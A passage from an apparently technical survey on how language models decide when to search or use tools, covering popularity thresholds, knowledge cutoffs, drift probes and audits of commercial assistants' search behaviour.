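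Part of the disagreement comes from how the two papers define needing a tool. Sun and colleagues label a question as needing one if the model gets a single unaided answer wrong, and Cheng and colleagues do so if it gets any of ten answers wrong. If a model has a 90% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, the question has a 10% chance of being labeled as needing a tool under the first rule and a 65% chance under the second. A probe trained on the stricter labels has to make a finer distinction, between questions the model always gets right and those it nearly always gets right.

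A stricter test also classifies more questions as needing a tool. When Cheng and colleagues raised the number of attempts per question from 5 to 15, the average share of TruthfulQA questions needing a tool rose from 22.5% to 31.4%. *Learning to Trust Your Feelings* gives probes an easier task. It counts a question as known if all five answers are right and unknown if all five are wrong, which leaves out the mixed cases, where the decision is hardest.

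The type of question probably matters more. Cheng and colleagues point out that a long sum looks harder than a short one, but the wording of a factual question reveals little about whether a model knows the answer. Sun and colleagues' results support this explanation, because their probes also became weaker on existing factual questions.

The two groups also use different layers and metrics. Sun and colleagues combine the activations from all layers and report AUROC, while Cheng and colleagues read one layer at a time and report MCC, which can't be converted directly to AUROC. In the When2Tool tests, probes that read a single layer had AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.93, a little below those of probes that read every layer, so the choice of layers explains only a small part of the difference between the groups' results.

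For a model with a search engine, the factual results are the better guide. A signal with an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.84 can help a system skip some unnecessary searches, but a system that relied on that signal alone would also skip some necessary ones.

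## Rare facts and the popularity boundary

A system can also estimate what a model knows without examining its internals. Models recall facts about widely discussed subjects much better than facts about obscure ones, so a subject's popularity is a clue to whether the model needs to search. Researchers often measure popularity by the subject's Wikipedia page views, which a system can look up before the model writes anything.

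### Why models fail to learn rare facts

A model sees some facts thousands of times in training and others only once or twice. Repetition helps, but how often a fact appears relative to everything else matters more. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* by training small models on ordinary web text mixed with made-up biographies, each giving a person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer.

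A model with 70 million parameters recalled under 1% of the details in a set of biographies when they made up 25% of its training text, and 58% when they made up 45%. Longer training barely helped. When the share was 20%, the model's accuracy was still near zero after it had seen each biography about 3,000 times.

Gu and colleagues explain this as competition for limited capacity. Training rewards a model for predicting text well on average. If a fact comes up with frequency *f*, using one bit of capacity to store part of it improves the average prediction in proportion to *f*. The model could instead use that bit to predict the rest of its training text slightly better. This second benefit shrinks as models grow, because a large model has already captured the most useful patterns. A fact is worth learning only if the first benefit is larger, which sets a minimum frequency:

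threshold frequency ∝ 1 / M^(α + 1)

Here *M* is the model's size and α describes how quickly its predictions of web text improve with size. Gu and colleagues' measurements on web text implied an exponent of 1.28, and the biographies gave 1.15. With an exponent of 1.15, a model ten times larger can learn facts that appear about 14 times less often.

The theory also implies that a model can learn more facts when its training data contains fewer of them. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on biographies of 1.28 million people, had an accuracy of 0.4%. When the researchers removed half the people but kept the biographies' share of the training text the same, each remaining biography appeared twice as often and accuracy rose to 37%.

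In natural text, the cutoff is less sharp. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) used software to label the people, places and things mentioned in each passage of English Wikipedia, then trained models with up to 1 billion parameters on it. With these labels, they could count the passages that mention both a question's subject and its answer. On PopQA, their models reached 66% accuracy on questions whose subject and answer often appeared together, but only 7.4% overall. Larger models did better on facts found in at least 100 passages but hardly any better on rarer ones. Still, the largest model learned some facts that appeared in ten passages or fewer and forgot some that appeared in over 1,000.

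### The origin of the popularity rule

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) introduced PopQA in *When Not to Trust Language Models*. They generated its 14,000 questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, using templates for 16 types of relation, such as a film's director or a person's occupation. Each question's popularity score is the monthly page views of its subject's Wikipedia article.

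The researchers first tested ten models without search. OpenAI's GPT-3 davinci-003 answered 35% of all questions correctly, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects. Models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16% on those 4,000, so greater size helped mostly with popular subjects.

Mallen and colleagues then gave the models one Wikipedia paragraph with each question. With Contriever, a neural search system, choosing the paragraph, davinci-003's accuracy rose by about 7 points. The average hides losses as well as gains:

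| Share of all questions | Right with retrieval | Wrong with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| **Right from memory** | 24% | 10% |
| **Wrong from memory** | 17% | 49% |

Retrieval helped most on obscure subjects, while on popular ones the model did as well or better from memory alone. The retrieved paragraph contained the right answer in 88% of the cases where retrieval corrected a wrong answer, compared with 14% of the cases where it turned a right answer into a wrong one.

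In this table, always answering from memory scores 34% and always retrieving scores 41%. A system that could tell in advance which of the two answers would be right would score 51%.

### Adaptive Retrieval

To capture some of that difference, Mallen and colleagues proposed a method called Adaptive Retrieval, which retrieves only when a subject's popularity is below a threshold. The threshold is different for each type of relation. Setting it takes four steps:

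1. Collect practice questions for one relation, such as "Who was the director of [film]?", and look up each subject's page views.
2. Ask the model every question twice, once from memory and once with a retrieved paragraph, and mark both answers.
3. Try different thresholds. For each one, use the retrieval answers for subjects below it and the memory answers for the rest, and calculate the accuracy of this combination.
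4. Keep the threshold with the highest accuracy, then repeat the process for the next relation.

For each new question, the system identifies the subject and relation, looks up the subject's page views, and compares them with the threshold for that relation.

#### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 500 practice questions about film directors, 100 in each of five popularity bands. In this made-up example, the first two percentage columns show the two accuracy curves. The last column shows the accuracy on all 500 questions if the system retrieves for that band and every less popular one.

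| Monthly page views | From memory | With retrieval | Overall accuracy if the system retrieves up to this band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 10% | 45% | 51.0% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 20% | 50% | 57.0% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 40% | 52% | **59.4%** |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 65% | 55% | 57.4% |
| Over 100,000 | 85% | 60% | 52.4% |

Never retrieving would give 44%. The best threshold is 10,000 page views, where the two curves cross. For a relation the model can guess well at every level of popularity, the curves might not cross, and the best policy would be never to retrieve.

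The developer measures accuracy both with and without retrieval, so the threshold reflects the average gain from searching as well as the need for it. Mallen and colleagues chose thresholds for accuracy alone, but a developer could include the search cost k and a penalty c for wrong answers by searching only when (q − p)(1 + c) > k. In the third band, retrieval improves accuracy by 12 points. With a search cost of 0.25 and no penalty, that gain is worth only 0.12, so the threshold falls to 1,000 page views. With a penalty of 3, the gain is worth 0.48 and the threshold returns to 10,000.

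#### Results

Mallen and colleagues report that Adaptive Retrieval raised accuracy on PopQA by up to 10% and halved the cost of using GPT-3 through OpenAI's paid service. The best version scored 46.5%, 5.3 points above any method that treated all questions alike. For questions about popular subjects, it had davinci-003 write its own background paragraph before answering, a technique known as GenRead.

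Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gained much less, because they needed retrieval for nearly every question. A model with 20 billion parameters could skip retrieval for just over 20% of questions, and davinci-003 could skip it for 60% when paired with a keyword search.

The thresholds are out of date. The system used only the top paragraph from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and the one Contriever retrieved contained the answer just 42% of the time. A better search engine would make retrieval more accurate, so the system should search on more popular subjects too. With a model that remembers more facts, it should search less often. A developer can still use the procedure, but has to repeat it for each combination of model and search engine.

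### Popularity and recall in 2026

More recent models still recall less about obscure subjects. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, asked three models to list every fact they could about 600 subjects with Wikipedia articles. They split the subjects by popularity into three groups of 200, using the number of Wikidata statements about each subject as the measure. *Recall* is the share of facts in a reference collection that the model's list covered, and *precision* is the share of the model's statements that the reference texts supported.

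| | Rare (under 20 statements) | Middle (20 to 49) | Popular (50 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, recall | 0.242 | 0.285 | 0.387 |
| GPT-5.4, precision | 0.757 | 0.745 | 0.792 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, recall | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.362 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, precision | 0.512 | 0.510 | 0.630 |
| Llama 4 Scout, recall | 0.075 | 0.059 | 0.081 |
| Llama 4 Scout, precision | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.542 |

GPT-5.4 listed far more of the known facts about popular subjects than about rare ones, but its statements about rare subjects were almost as accurate. DeepSeek V3.2 was less accurate on the rare and middle groups. Llama 4 Scout listed so few facts about any subject that popularity made almost no difference.

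These recall figures aren't comparable with accuracy on PopQA, since a model may leave out a fact it could give if asked. The prompt also told the models to expect 50 to 100 facts for very popular subjects and perhaps only 5 or 10 for less popular ones, so some of the drop in recall may come from the instructions. But the test leaves out the most obscure subjects, since even those in the rare group had a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters and ten or more Wikidata statements.

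In a separate test, Giordano and Razniewski tested the models on 100 things that do not exist, such as the Valdora Strait. The prompt told the models to return an empty list for unknown subjects. GPT-5.4 still invented facts for 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91. A popularity check would catch many such cases, because an invented strait has no Wikipedia page views.

### Where popularity is a poor guide

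#### Obscure facts about famous subjects

Page views measure interest in a subject, but a model has to remember a particular fact about it. A question about Albert Einstein's occupation gets the same popularity score as one about his landlord in Bern. Page views would also mislead a system deciding whether to look up the price of gold or silver in New Delhi, because both metals are popular subjects.

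Gottesman and colleagues compared several predictors of which PopQA questions their model would answer correctly. The best predictor was the number of training passages that mention both the subject and the answer. It did better than page views for either one, and better than the number of passages that mention only one of them. They found the same pattern in models trained on much more than Wikipedia.

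A system can't simply replace page views with this count, because calculating it requires knowing the answer. It could let the model draft an answer and then check how often the subject and that answer appear together, but most developers can't access the training data of the models they use.

A system with a threshold based on page views would also answer from memory on popular subjects, where Cheang and colleagues found that errors from association were most common. Adding a probe would not fully solve this, because a model's activations seldom reveal such errors.

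#### Answers that are easy to guess

A low popularity score can also make a question look harder than it is. PopQA includes a question about which country the Valea Seacă River is in. The river's popularity score is only 2, but its name is Romanian, so a model can guess Romania without having learned anything about the river. Some other kinds of question have few possible answers, so a model can do fairly well by choosing a common one, such as red for a colour.

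Mallen and colleagues found that popularity had little to do with accuracy for questions about countries and sports, where the models often scored well. It mattered more for occupations, authors and film directors, which are harder to guess. This is why Adaptive Retrieval has a separate popularity threshold for each relation, or kind of fact. A chatbot using these thresholds would first have to work out what kind of fact a question asks for, because real users' questions don't come from the study's 16 templates.

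It would also have to find the right Wikipedia page. Mallen and colleagues tried to match the subjects in another question set to Wikidata entries and found a unique match for only 82% of the questions.

#### Page views and training frequency

Researchers use page views as a substitute for how often a subject appears in a model's training data, which most companies keep private. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) used the OLMo 3 models, whose 7.4 trillion tokens of training data are public. It counted mentions of people, places, organisations, artworks and products in that data and compared the counts with Wikipedia page views.

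The comparison covered 2,000 subjects and used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put subjects in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Subjects | Correlation between page views and training mentions |
|---|---|
| All 2,000 | 0.76 |
| The 1,000 with the most mentions | 0.41 |
| The 1,000 with the fewest mentions | 0.10 |

The figures are averages across the five types of subject. The first figure makes page views look better than they are because, for each type, the researchers kept only the 200 most mentioned and 200 least mentioned out of 5,000. Even a rough measure can tell those extremes apart. Among the least mentioned people, the correlation was 0.003, so page views were useless for ranking them.

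For Adaptive Retrieval, this matters little if the threshold falls between famous and obscure subjects, because page views separate the two groups well. But as models learn rarer facts, the best threshold moves towards subjects that page views rank badly.

For the least mentioned subjects, a model's own popularity ratings may be slightly more useful. Mozafari and colleagues asked the 32-billion-parameter OLMo model to rate each subject's popularity from 0 to 1,000. Among the least mentioned subjects, its ratings correlated at 0.24 with how often they appeared in the training data. Asking it to compare subjects in pairs raised the correlation to 0.31 but required millions of prompts. Both correlations are too low to rely on either method alone.

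#### A boundary that moves with each model

Gu and colleagues also used PopQA to measure how the boundary depends on model size. For each of 30 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, they found the lowest popularity above which the model answered at least 60% of questions correctly. Larger models generally had lower thresholds, as the theory of limited capacity predicts.

Size alone does not determine the threshold, though. When the researchers worked backward from GPT-4's threshold to estimate its size, they got 514 billion parameters, with a 95% confidence interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion. Models with the same threshold can evidently differ greatly in size. In Giordano and Razniewski's main test, Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion parameters, also did worse than Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion.

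Later training can also move the boundary. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) describes CorVer, a method that rewards a model for associations that a body of text supports. Across six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, it raised PopQA accuracy by an average of 12.3 points on the most popular quarter of subjects and 7.0 points on the least popular. The two middle quarters gained 5.2 and 7.6 points. A developer who set a threshold before such training would need to measure it again.

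### Do models search more on rare subjects?

In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-4B was about equally likely to search for rare and popular subjects. They divided PopQA into ten bands of popularity, took 40 questions from each, and measured the probability that the model would begin its reply with a search call. If the model recognised its weakness on rare subjects, it would search more often for them, even without an external threshold.

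The instructions allowed the model to search but did not require or encourage it. On 200 questions from the least popular tenth, the model almost never searched and got only 29% right.

The researchers then *steered* the model by adding a fixed pattern to its activations that made tool calls more likely. The additional searches were mainly for less popular subjects. The model's activations therefore seem to contain some information about which subjects it knows less well, although its normal decisions to search hardly reflect that information. This fits the gap Cheng and colleagues found between when a model needs a tool and when it uses one.

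Steering also raised accuracy on the 200 rare questions to 56%, with about 1.1 searches per question. This isn't evidence that the model searches selectively, because every subject in the sample was obscure, so searching for all of them was a good policy.

Larger commercial models can behave differently. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on writing reference entries for scientific papers. Overall, the models searched for 97.4% of the entries. GPT-5 skipped the search for 49 papers, 48 of them popular. It was 85.1% accurate on those 49, close to the three models' average of 84.2% when they searched.

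GPT-5 thus answered from memory almost only when it had good reason to, but it did so for just 12.2% of the popular papers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched for 99.9% of all entries, so popularity could hardly have influenced its decisions. For recent papers, all three models searched more than 97% of the time, yet got only 65% of the details right. They searched when they needed to, but often failed to make good use of the results.

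## Recent and changing facts

Page views can't show whether a fact is still true. The coach of a famous football club is a popular subject, and a model may remember last season's coach perfectly and still give the wrong name today. Time causes trouble for memory in three situations:

| Situation | Example | What the model has in memory |
|---|---|---|
| The event came after the training cutoff | The fall in a metal's price on 18 November 2025 | Nothing |
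| The fact has changed since the cutoff | A club that has replaced its coach | An answer that was once right |
| The event came shortly before the cutoff | A reform adopted a few weeks before the company collected its data | A little text about the new situation and a lot about the old one |

Models often show signs of not knowing about events after their training cutoff. Without a search tool, the five models Pathirage and Srijomkwan tested abstained on 43% to 77% of questions about such events, and on at most 0.5% of questions about familiar facts. Models show much less sign of doubt when a fact they learned has since changed, because their training data gave them an answer and good reason to be confident in it.

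### How a correct memory expires

Suppose a fact changes at random moments, *h* times a year on average. The chance that it has not changed *t* years after the cutoff is e^(−ht). If the model's memory was right with probability p₀ at the cutoff, the chance that it is still right is

p = p₀ × e^(−ht)

In a made-up example, an office changes hands every four years on average (h = 0.25), and a model was 98% likely to know the holder at its cutoff. Eighteen months after the cutoff, the model's chance of being right from memory is 0.98 × e^(−0.375), or about 0.67. The table gives the same calculation for other rates and times.

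| How often the fact changes | After 6 months | After 18 months | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 50 years | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Once in 4 years | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Once a year | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

By the rule for searching, a search is worthwhile once *p* falls below 0.94 if it would give the right answer 95% of the time and the penalty is 0.01 for searching and zero for errors. This happens two months after the cutoff for the office holder and about two years after it for a fact that changes once in 50 years.

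The constant rate is a simplification. A government with a fixed four-year term is unlikely to change in its first year and may well change at the end of its fourth.

The model's confidence is unreliable here because it is at best an estimate of p₀. The training text mentions the old office holder many times and never mentions the successor, so the model gives the old name a high probability and repeats it each time it answers. Its confidence leaves out the factor e^(−ht), which depends on the current date. A model perfectly calibrated on its training period would therefore become overconfident as time passed, even if its weights stayed the same.

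### Detecting an outdated answer

A model's activations may contain clues that a fact is likely to have changed. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) looked for these clues using 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts concerning heads of government, head coaches, chairs of organisations and owners of companies. Wikidata records when each holder started and finished. A fact counted as *drifted* if the holder at the model's cutoff differed from the holder in a later copy of Wikidata. For example, Llama 2 named Thomas Tuchel as the coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, but the coach was Luis Enrique.

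The researchers trained a linear probe on each of six open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Each probe used the activations at the first word of the model's answer, so a system using one has to let the model start answering before deciding whether to search. A probe could score well just by using the year in the question, since more facts have changed by later years. To prevent this, the main test used only questions about years after the cutoff.

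The probes predicted drift with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.93. Adding the questions about earlier years, which the main test left out, raised the AUROCs to between 0.94 and 0.98, probably because the probes could then use the year as a clue. Methods for detecting uncertainty, inconsistency or error averaged AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.56, close to chance.

A probe might succeed just by learning which facts change often. To check this, Elbadry and colleagues predicted drift with the formula above, which uses each fact's past rate of change and the time since the cutoff and needs no access to the model. On facts with at least one recorded change before the cutoff, the formula had an AUROC of 0.71, better than any confidence method, while the probe reached 0.91. On facts with no earlier change, the formula did no better than chance, while the probe reached 0.78.

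The researchers also gave pairs of models the same questions about facts that had changed between the two models' cutoffs. The model with the earlier cutoff got the higher drift score at least 97.5% of the time. This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because each model had its own probe, trained on labels that depended on that model's cutoff.

In a simulation, a system could check only 20% of its answers. Choosing them at random would catch about 20% of the outdated ones.

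| How the system chose what to check | Outdated answers caught |
|---|---|
| Drift probe | 63% |
| Past rate of change | 49% |
| Entropy of the first token | 45% |
| Probe trained to detect wrong answers | 29% |

Entropy did better here than its near-chance AUROC would suggest, so uncertainty is of some use for this purpose. The count of past changes did slightly better still, and a developer can use it with any commercial model. A drift probe's training labels come from facts that have changed since the cutoff, so a developer has to wait until enough facts have changed before training one.

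### Estimating how often an answer changes

Most questions don't come with a dated history for calculating *h*, so a model would have to estimate it from the question. Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026) tested this in *How often do Answers Change?* with 4,031 questions and 12 classes, ranging from answers expected to change within an hour to those expected never to change.

Six open models chose a class from the question alone. Gemma 3 27B, with examples in its prompt, had the best result at 52%, and its choice was within one class of the label 79% of the time. The labels are uncertain. Each is the most common answer Llama 3.3 70B gave when asked the same thing 13 times, and the labels matched the majority view of human annotators on 76% of a 240-question sample.

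A rough estimate of how often a fact changes is often enough to decide whether to search. Suppose a model treats a fact that changes once a year as one that changes every four years. Eighteen months after the cutoff, this error raises the estimate of *p* from 0.22 to 0.67, but a quick search is worthwhile at either value. Treating the fact as one that never changes is a more serious error.

How often a fact changes can also depend on the moment. The leader of the Olympic medal table may change several times a day during the Games and not at all for the next two years. Piryani and colleagues asked Gemma 3 to classify how often the answers to such questions change. They gave it two descriptions of the situation for each question, each with a different correct class. It was right 47% of the time with one description and 45% with the other, but right with both for only 15% of questions. If the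 two results had been independent, it would have been right with both for about 21%. The model apparently tended to choose the same class for both descriptions.

### Where a model's knowledge ends

The formula also needs *t*, the time since the cutoff. Subtracting the developer's stated cutoff from today's date may underestimate *t*.

In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023. They found the month whose versions each model predicted best and called it the model's *effective cutoff*. For models trained on a dataset called the Pile, the effective cutoff matched the date of the Wikipedia copy in the data, March 2020. The RedPajama model's data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the model predicted versions from 2019 best.

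The researchers traced the lag to two causes. New crawls of the web contain many old pages, including outdated copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. Software that removes duplicates also misses copies that differ slightly, so several old versions of an article can outweigh the new one.

A lag between a model's effective and stated cutoffs matters most for facts that change. If the office-holder model's effective cutoff is a year earlier than its stated one, its chance of being right 18 months after the stated cutoff is 0.52 instead of 0.67.

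#### Stated, believed and measured cutoffs

*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) measured models' cutoffs by asking them 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 2, and an algorithm found the dates at which the average score dropped. The researchers also asked each model to state its cutoff.

| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Model's own reply | Measured drops |
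|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

A model can't observe when its training data ends, so it answers questions about its cutoff from memory, and its answer may reflect text about older models. A model that places its cutoff too early, as GPT-OSS-120B does, may search for things it already knows.

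Claude Sonnet 4 scored lower on events shortly before its cutoff than on older ones. Its average score was 1.25 for events before February 2023, 0.93 for the next 22 months and 0.05 after that. People keep writing about an event for years, so training data tends to contain less text about recent events. Gu and colleagues found that a fact must reach a minimum frequency before a model learns it, which would make this problem worse.

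More than a dozen models from nine companies had a drop in February 2023. These drops seem more likely to have a shared cause, such as harder questions from that point on or common sources of web text, than to come from matching training schedules. Pęzik and colleagues suggest instead that the earlier drops may mark separate stages of training.

#### Knowing a fact and claiming to know it

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, compared what models know with what they claim to know, using 2,226 dated American economic statistics, share prices and interest-rate decisions from 1999 to 2026. In one version of each question, a model chose among three or four values. In another, each value appeared twice, once with "I know this value" and once with a statement that the model did not know and was guessing.

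The researchers measured accuracy on 1,340 facts, leaving out those that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's figure. Chance was about 27%. GPT-5 chose correctly on 76% of the 1,340 but claimed to know only 38% of the full set. The paper's other figures imply that it claimed to know about 45% of the 1,340, which is still far below its accuracy. When GPT-5 denied knowing a value, it still chose the correct one 61% of the time.

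Some of these denials are reasonable. Like the people in Hart's experiments, a model may recognise the right answer among several options but be unable to produce it without them, and users' questions usually don't include options. GPT-5 was right on 59% of share prices and claimed to know 5%, but few users would want a price to the cent from memory.

Llama-3.3-70B made the more dangerous mistake: its accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, but its rate of claiming knowledge stayed high until early 2023, seven quarters later. On news events, LLMLagBench found the same model's final drop in performance in September 2023. Evidently a model's knowledge can end at different times for different kinds of fact, so no single cutoff date describes it.

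### When a model has the new fact but gives the old one

On 1 July 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34. The reform changed thousands of facts at once, and Phan and Nguyen (2026) used it to test 67 models in *ViAdminShift*. In their main questions, they gave an old commune with its district and province and asked which province it was in. For a commune in the former province of Bình Dương, the answer is now Ho Chi Minh City.

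A model counted as knowing about the 2025 reform if it gave the new province for at least half of 80 communes that had changed province when the question mentioned the reform. At least 20 models met this threshold. When the question didn't mention the reform, 14 of the 20 gave the new province alone in at most 11% of their answers. Most of them gave the new answer when the question began with "as of" and a recent month and year, and six models then got every commune right.

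The position of the date made a large difference. Chat services usually put today's date in the *system prompt*, the instructions a model receives before the conversation. With the date there and reasoning off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of their answers. When the date was in the question itself and models reasoned before answering, 7 of 8 never gave only the old province.

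Phan and Nguyen acknowledge that a question naming an abolished district could be read as asking about the old map, so they also asked about communes whose new names had also existed before the reform, using those names. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 then usually gave the new province first, so their earlier answers had probably followed the question's wording. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province 82% of the time.

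Hinting at a change can also cause errors. When the question included a date, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 wrongly placed communes from unchanged provinces in neighbouring provinces, which lowered their accuracy on those communes by about 20 points. MiniMax-M3, which did not meet the standard for knowing the reform, went from 0% to 43% correct when the question mentioned the reform, probably by guessing a likely neighbouring province.

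A search can fail to correct an outdated memory because old pages stay online. Phan and Nguyen gave models one passage from before the reform and one from after it. Seven small models without prior knowledge of the reform gave outdated answers 14% to 30% of the time, and labelling the passages with their dates lowered that rate by at most 4 percentage points. Five models with that knowledge gave outdated answers at most 5% of the time, though they also differed from the other seven in size or provider.

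### An audit of commercial products

Pathirage and Srijomkwan tested whether products with a search tool use it for recent facts. Half of their 400 multiple-choice questions asked about news from November 2025, and half asked about widely known facts on related themes. Every question included the option "not enough information". Five models answered each question once with their vendor's search tool and once without it.

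Without search, all five got at least 98.5% of the familiar questions right, so any search on those was unnecessary. With search available, the results were:

| Product | Searched on recent news | Searched on familiar facts | Accuracy on recent news | Awareness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 92% | 1% | 83% | 0.72 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 90% | 1% | 83% | 0.73 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 64% | 11% | 26% | −0.15 |
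| Mistral Small | 20% | 0% | 42% | −0.51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Not measurable | Not measurable | 59% | Not comparable |

The awareness score, which the researchers call the *Net Awareness Score*, covers only the questions about recent news. Each answer earns one of three marks:

- **+1** if the product searched and answered correctly
- **−1** if it did not search and was wrong, abstained, or was right for a reason that another model judged unsound
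- **0** if it searched without finding the right answer, or was right from memory for a sound reason

The score is the average mark, so it runs from −1 to 1. GPT-5 mini scored 0.72. It searched and answered correctly on 77% of the questions but lost about 0.05 for failing to search when it should have.

Mistral Small's low score depends heavily on how abstentions are scored. The model searched on 39 questions and got 38 of them right. It did not search on the other 152, and it chose "not enough information" for 90 of those. If those 90 abstentions counted as 0, its score would rise from −0.51 to about −0.04. The model often responded as though it lacked the answer but did not search for it, much like the small models in Cheng and colleagues' study of the knowing-doing gap.

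#### The effect of time cues

Of the 200 questions about recent news, 117 contained a time cue such as "2025", "recent" or "current". Only one of the familiar questions did. A product could therefore have done fairly well by searching whenever a question contained such a cue.

| | Searched, with a time cue | Searched, without one | Score, with a time cue | Score, without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
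| GPT-5 mini | 98% | 82% | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 99% | 77% | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Mistral Small | 34% | 2% | −0.28 | −0.81 |

Time cues explain only part of the two best products' behaviour. When questions had no time cue, the products still searched for about four in five of those about recent news, compared with one in a hundred of those about familiar facts. Perhaps unfamiliar names and details triggered the searches. The scores of 0.57 and 0.58 are based on 83 questions, and their 95% confidence intervals run from about 0.42 to 0.71.

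#### Flaws in the audit

The software counted every Gemini response as a search, so the study can't show when Gemini searches. Claude 3.5 Haiku often abstained after searching, sometimes with the explanation that the date was "future" or "fictional". The researchers suspect that their software failed to pass on the model's search results. They did not check the other products' search counts against the raw responses.

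Most of the products had instructions to search only for current information or obscure facts outside the model's knowledge. Mistral Small's instructions included this limit but GPT-5 mini's did not, so the comparison between them is unfair.

Language models wrote and checked the questions, and no person reviewed them. Some questions refer to "the article" without naming it, and at least one relies on a false date. These flaws may explain why the best products searched but still declined to answer about 12% of the questions. The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures do not describe current products.

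The choice of questions also limits the result. Asking about a textbook fact is very different from asking about a detail from one day's news. None of the study's categories isolates facts that have changed, where a model has a confident answer and less reason to search.

### Vendors' written rules

Vendors also tell their assistants how to account for their knowledge cutoff. Anthropic publishes the instructions for its chat apps in *System Prompts*. The April 2026 version for Claude Opus 4.7 gives the model's reliable cutoff as the end of January 2026 and supplies the current date. It tells Claude to answer as a well-informed person from January 2026 would when talking to someone today. On matters such as who holds an elected office, Claude should give its latest information and say that it may be outdated. If a tool such as search could supply missing information, Claude should use it before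 asking the user.

Anthropic's guide for developers has the simpler rule already mentioned for deciding when to search, which separates changing information from established facts. PPC Land, a trade news site, reported on a leaked Claude prompt with a similar division. The prompt's "never search" category included "facts that are timeless or stable".

GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast behaved much as such a rule requires, searching for news and answering textbook questions from memory. They searched less often when a question had no time cue, which suggests the rule would fail on questions about current facts that don't mention a time. For example, users who ask who coaches a club seldom add "as of today".

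The rule also relies on the model to judge which facts are stable. Before the reform of July 2025, a model would have had little reason to look up a commune's province, which seems like a stable fact. A model could not predict such a reform from a count of past changes either.

Stating both the cutoff and the current date, as Anthropic does, gives a model what it needs to calculate *t*. Phan and Nguyen's results suggest that this can help but isn't enough. Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open model whose system prompt normally includes both dates, gave the new province for 55% of the communes. When the researchers removed the dates, the figure fell to 9%.

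## How well models' search decisions match their needs

Vendors can give a model rules for when to search, but the model still has to apply them to each question. To judge its decision, researchers need to know what would have happened if it had made the other choice.

### Scoring a decision with three runs

Wu and colleagues measure this by giving a model each question under three conditions:

1. **Search forbidden.** The model answers from memory, which shows its need.
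2. **Search forced.** The model must search, but writes its own query. Comparing the score with the forbidden run gives the gain.
3. **Search optional.** The model decides whether to search.

One way to test a model's search decisions is to run it on the same question with search forbidden, required and optional. Comparing the first two runs shows whether searching was the better choice, and the third shows whether the model chose to search. If it names an arms treaty correctly both with and without search, but searches when it has the choice, it is over-searching.

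Many tests use a simpler method: researchers label each question as needing a search or not, and apply that label to every model. Pathirage and Srijomkwan did this with their questions about recent news. Fixed labels work well when the answer is newer than every model's training data, but poorly for older facts. One of the tasks Wu and colleagues use has 314 short factual questions, such as where the singer Usher was born. Without search, Llama-3.2-3B answered 17% of them correctly and GPT-5.5 answered 65%. Labeling them all as needing a search would be wrong for about one question in six with the small model and two in three with the large one.

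Measuring need and gain for each model takes more work, and one run per condition doesn't show whether the model would get the same result again. Cheng and colleagues reduce this problem when measuring need by asking each question ten times.

### Seven models on six tasks

Wu and colleagues tested six open models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on six tasks. The models had a search tool for three of them: describing the 500 entities from chat logs, answering 500 factual questions from real users, and answering the 314 short questions. The tool returned titles and snippets from up to five Google results, and the models could not open the pages. For the other three tasks, the models had a calculator to solve 1,319 word problems with large numbers and two sets of 1,000 multiplications.

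For the entity task, GPT-4o split each description into separate claims and checked them on the web. The score is the share of claims that were correct. A description with no claims scores zero, so answering "I don't know" scores the same as getting every claim wrong.

| Model | Released | Search forbidden | Search forced | Model chooses (share searched) | Best in hindsight (share searched) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
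| GPT-OSS-120B | August 2025 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | April 2025 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | July 2025 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 (95%) | 0.87 (60%) |
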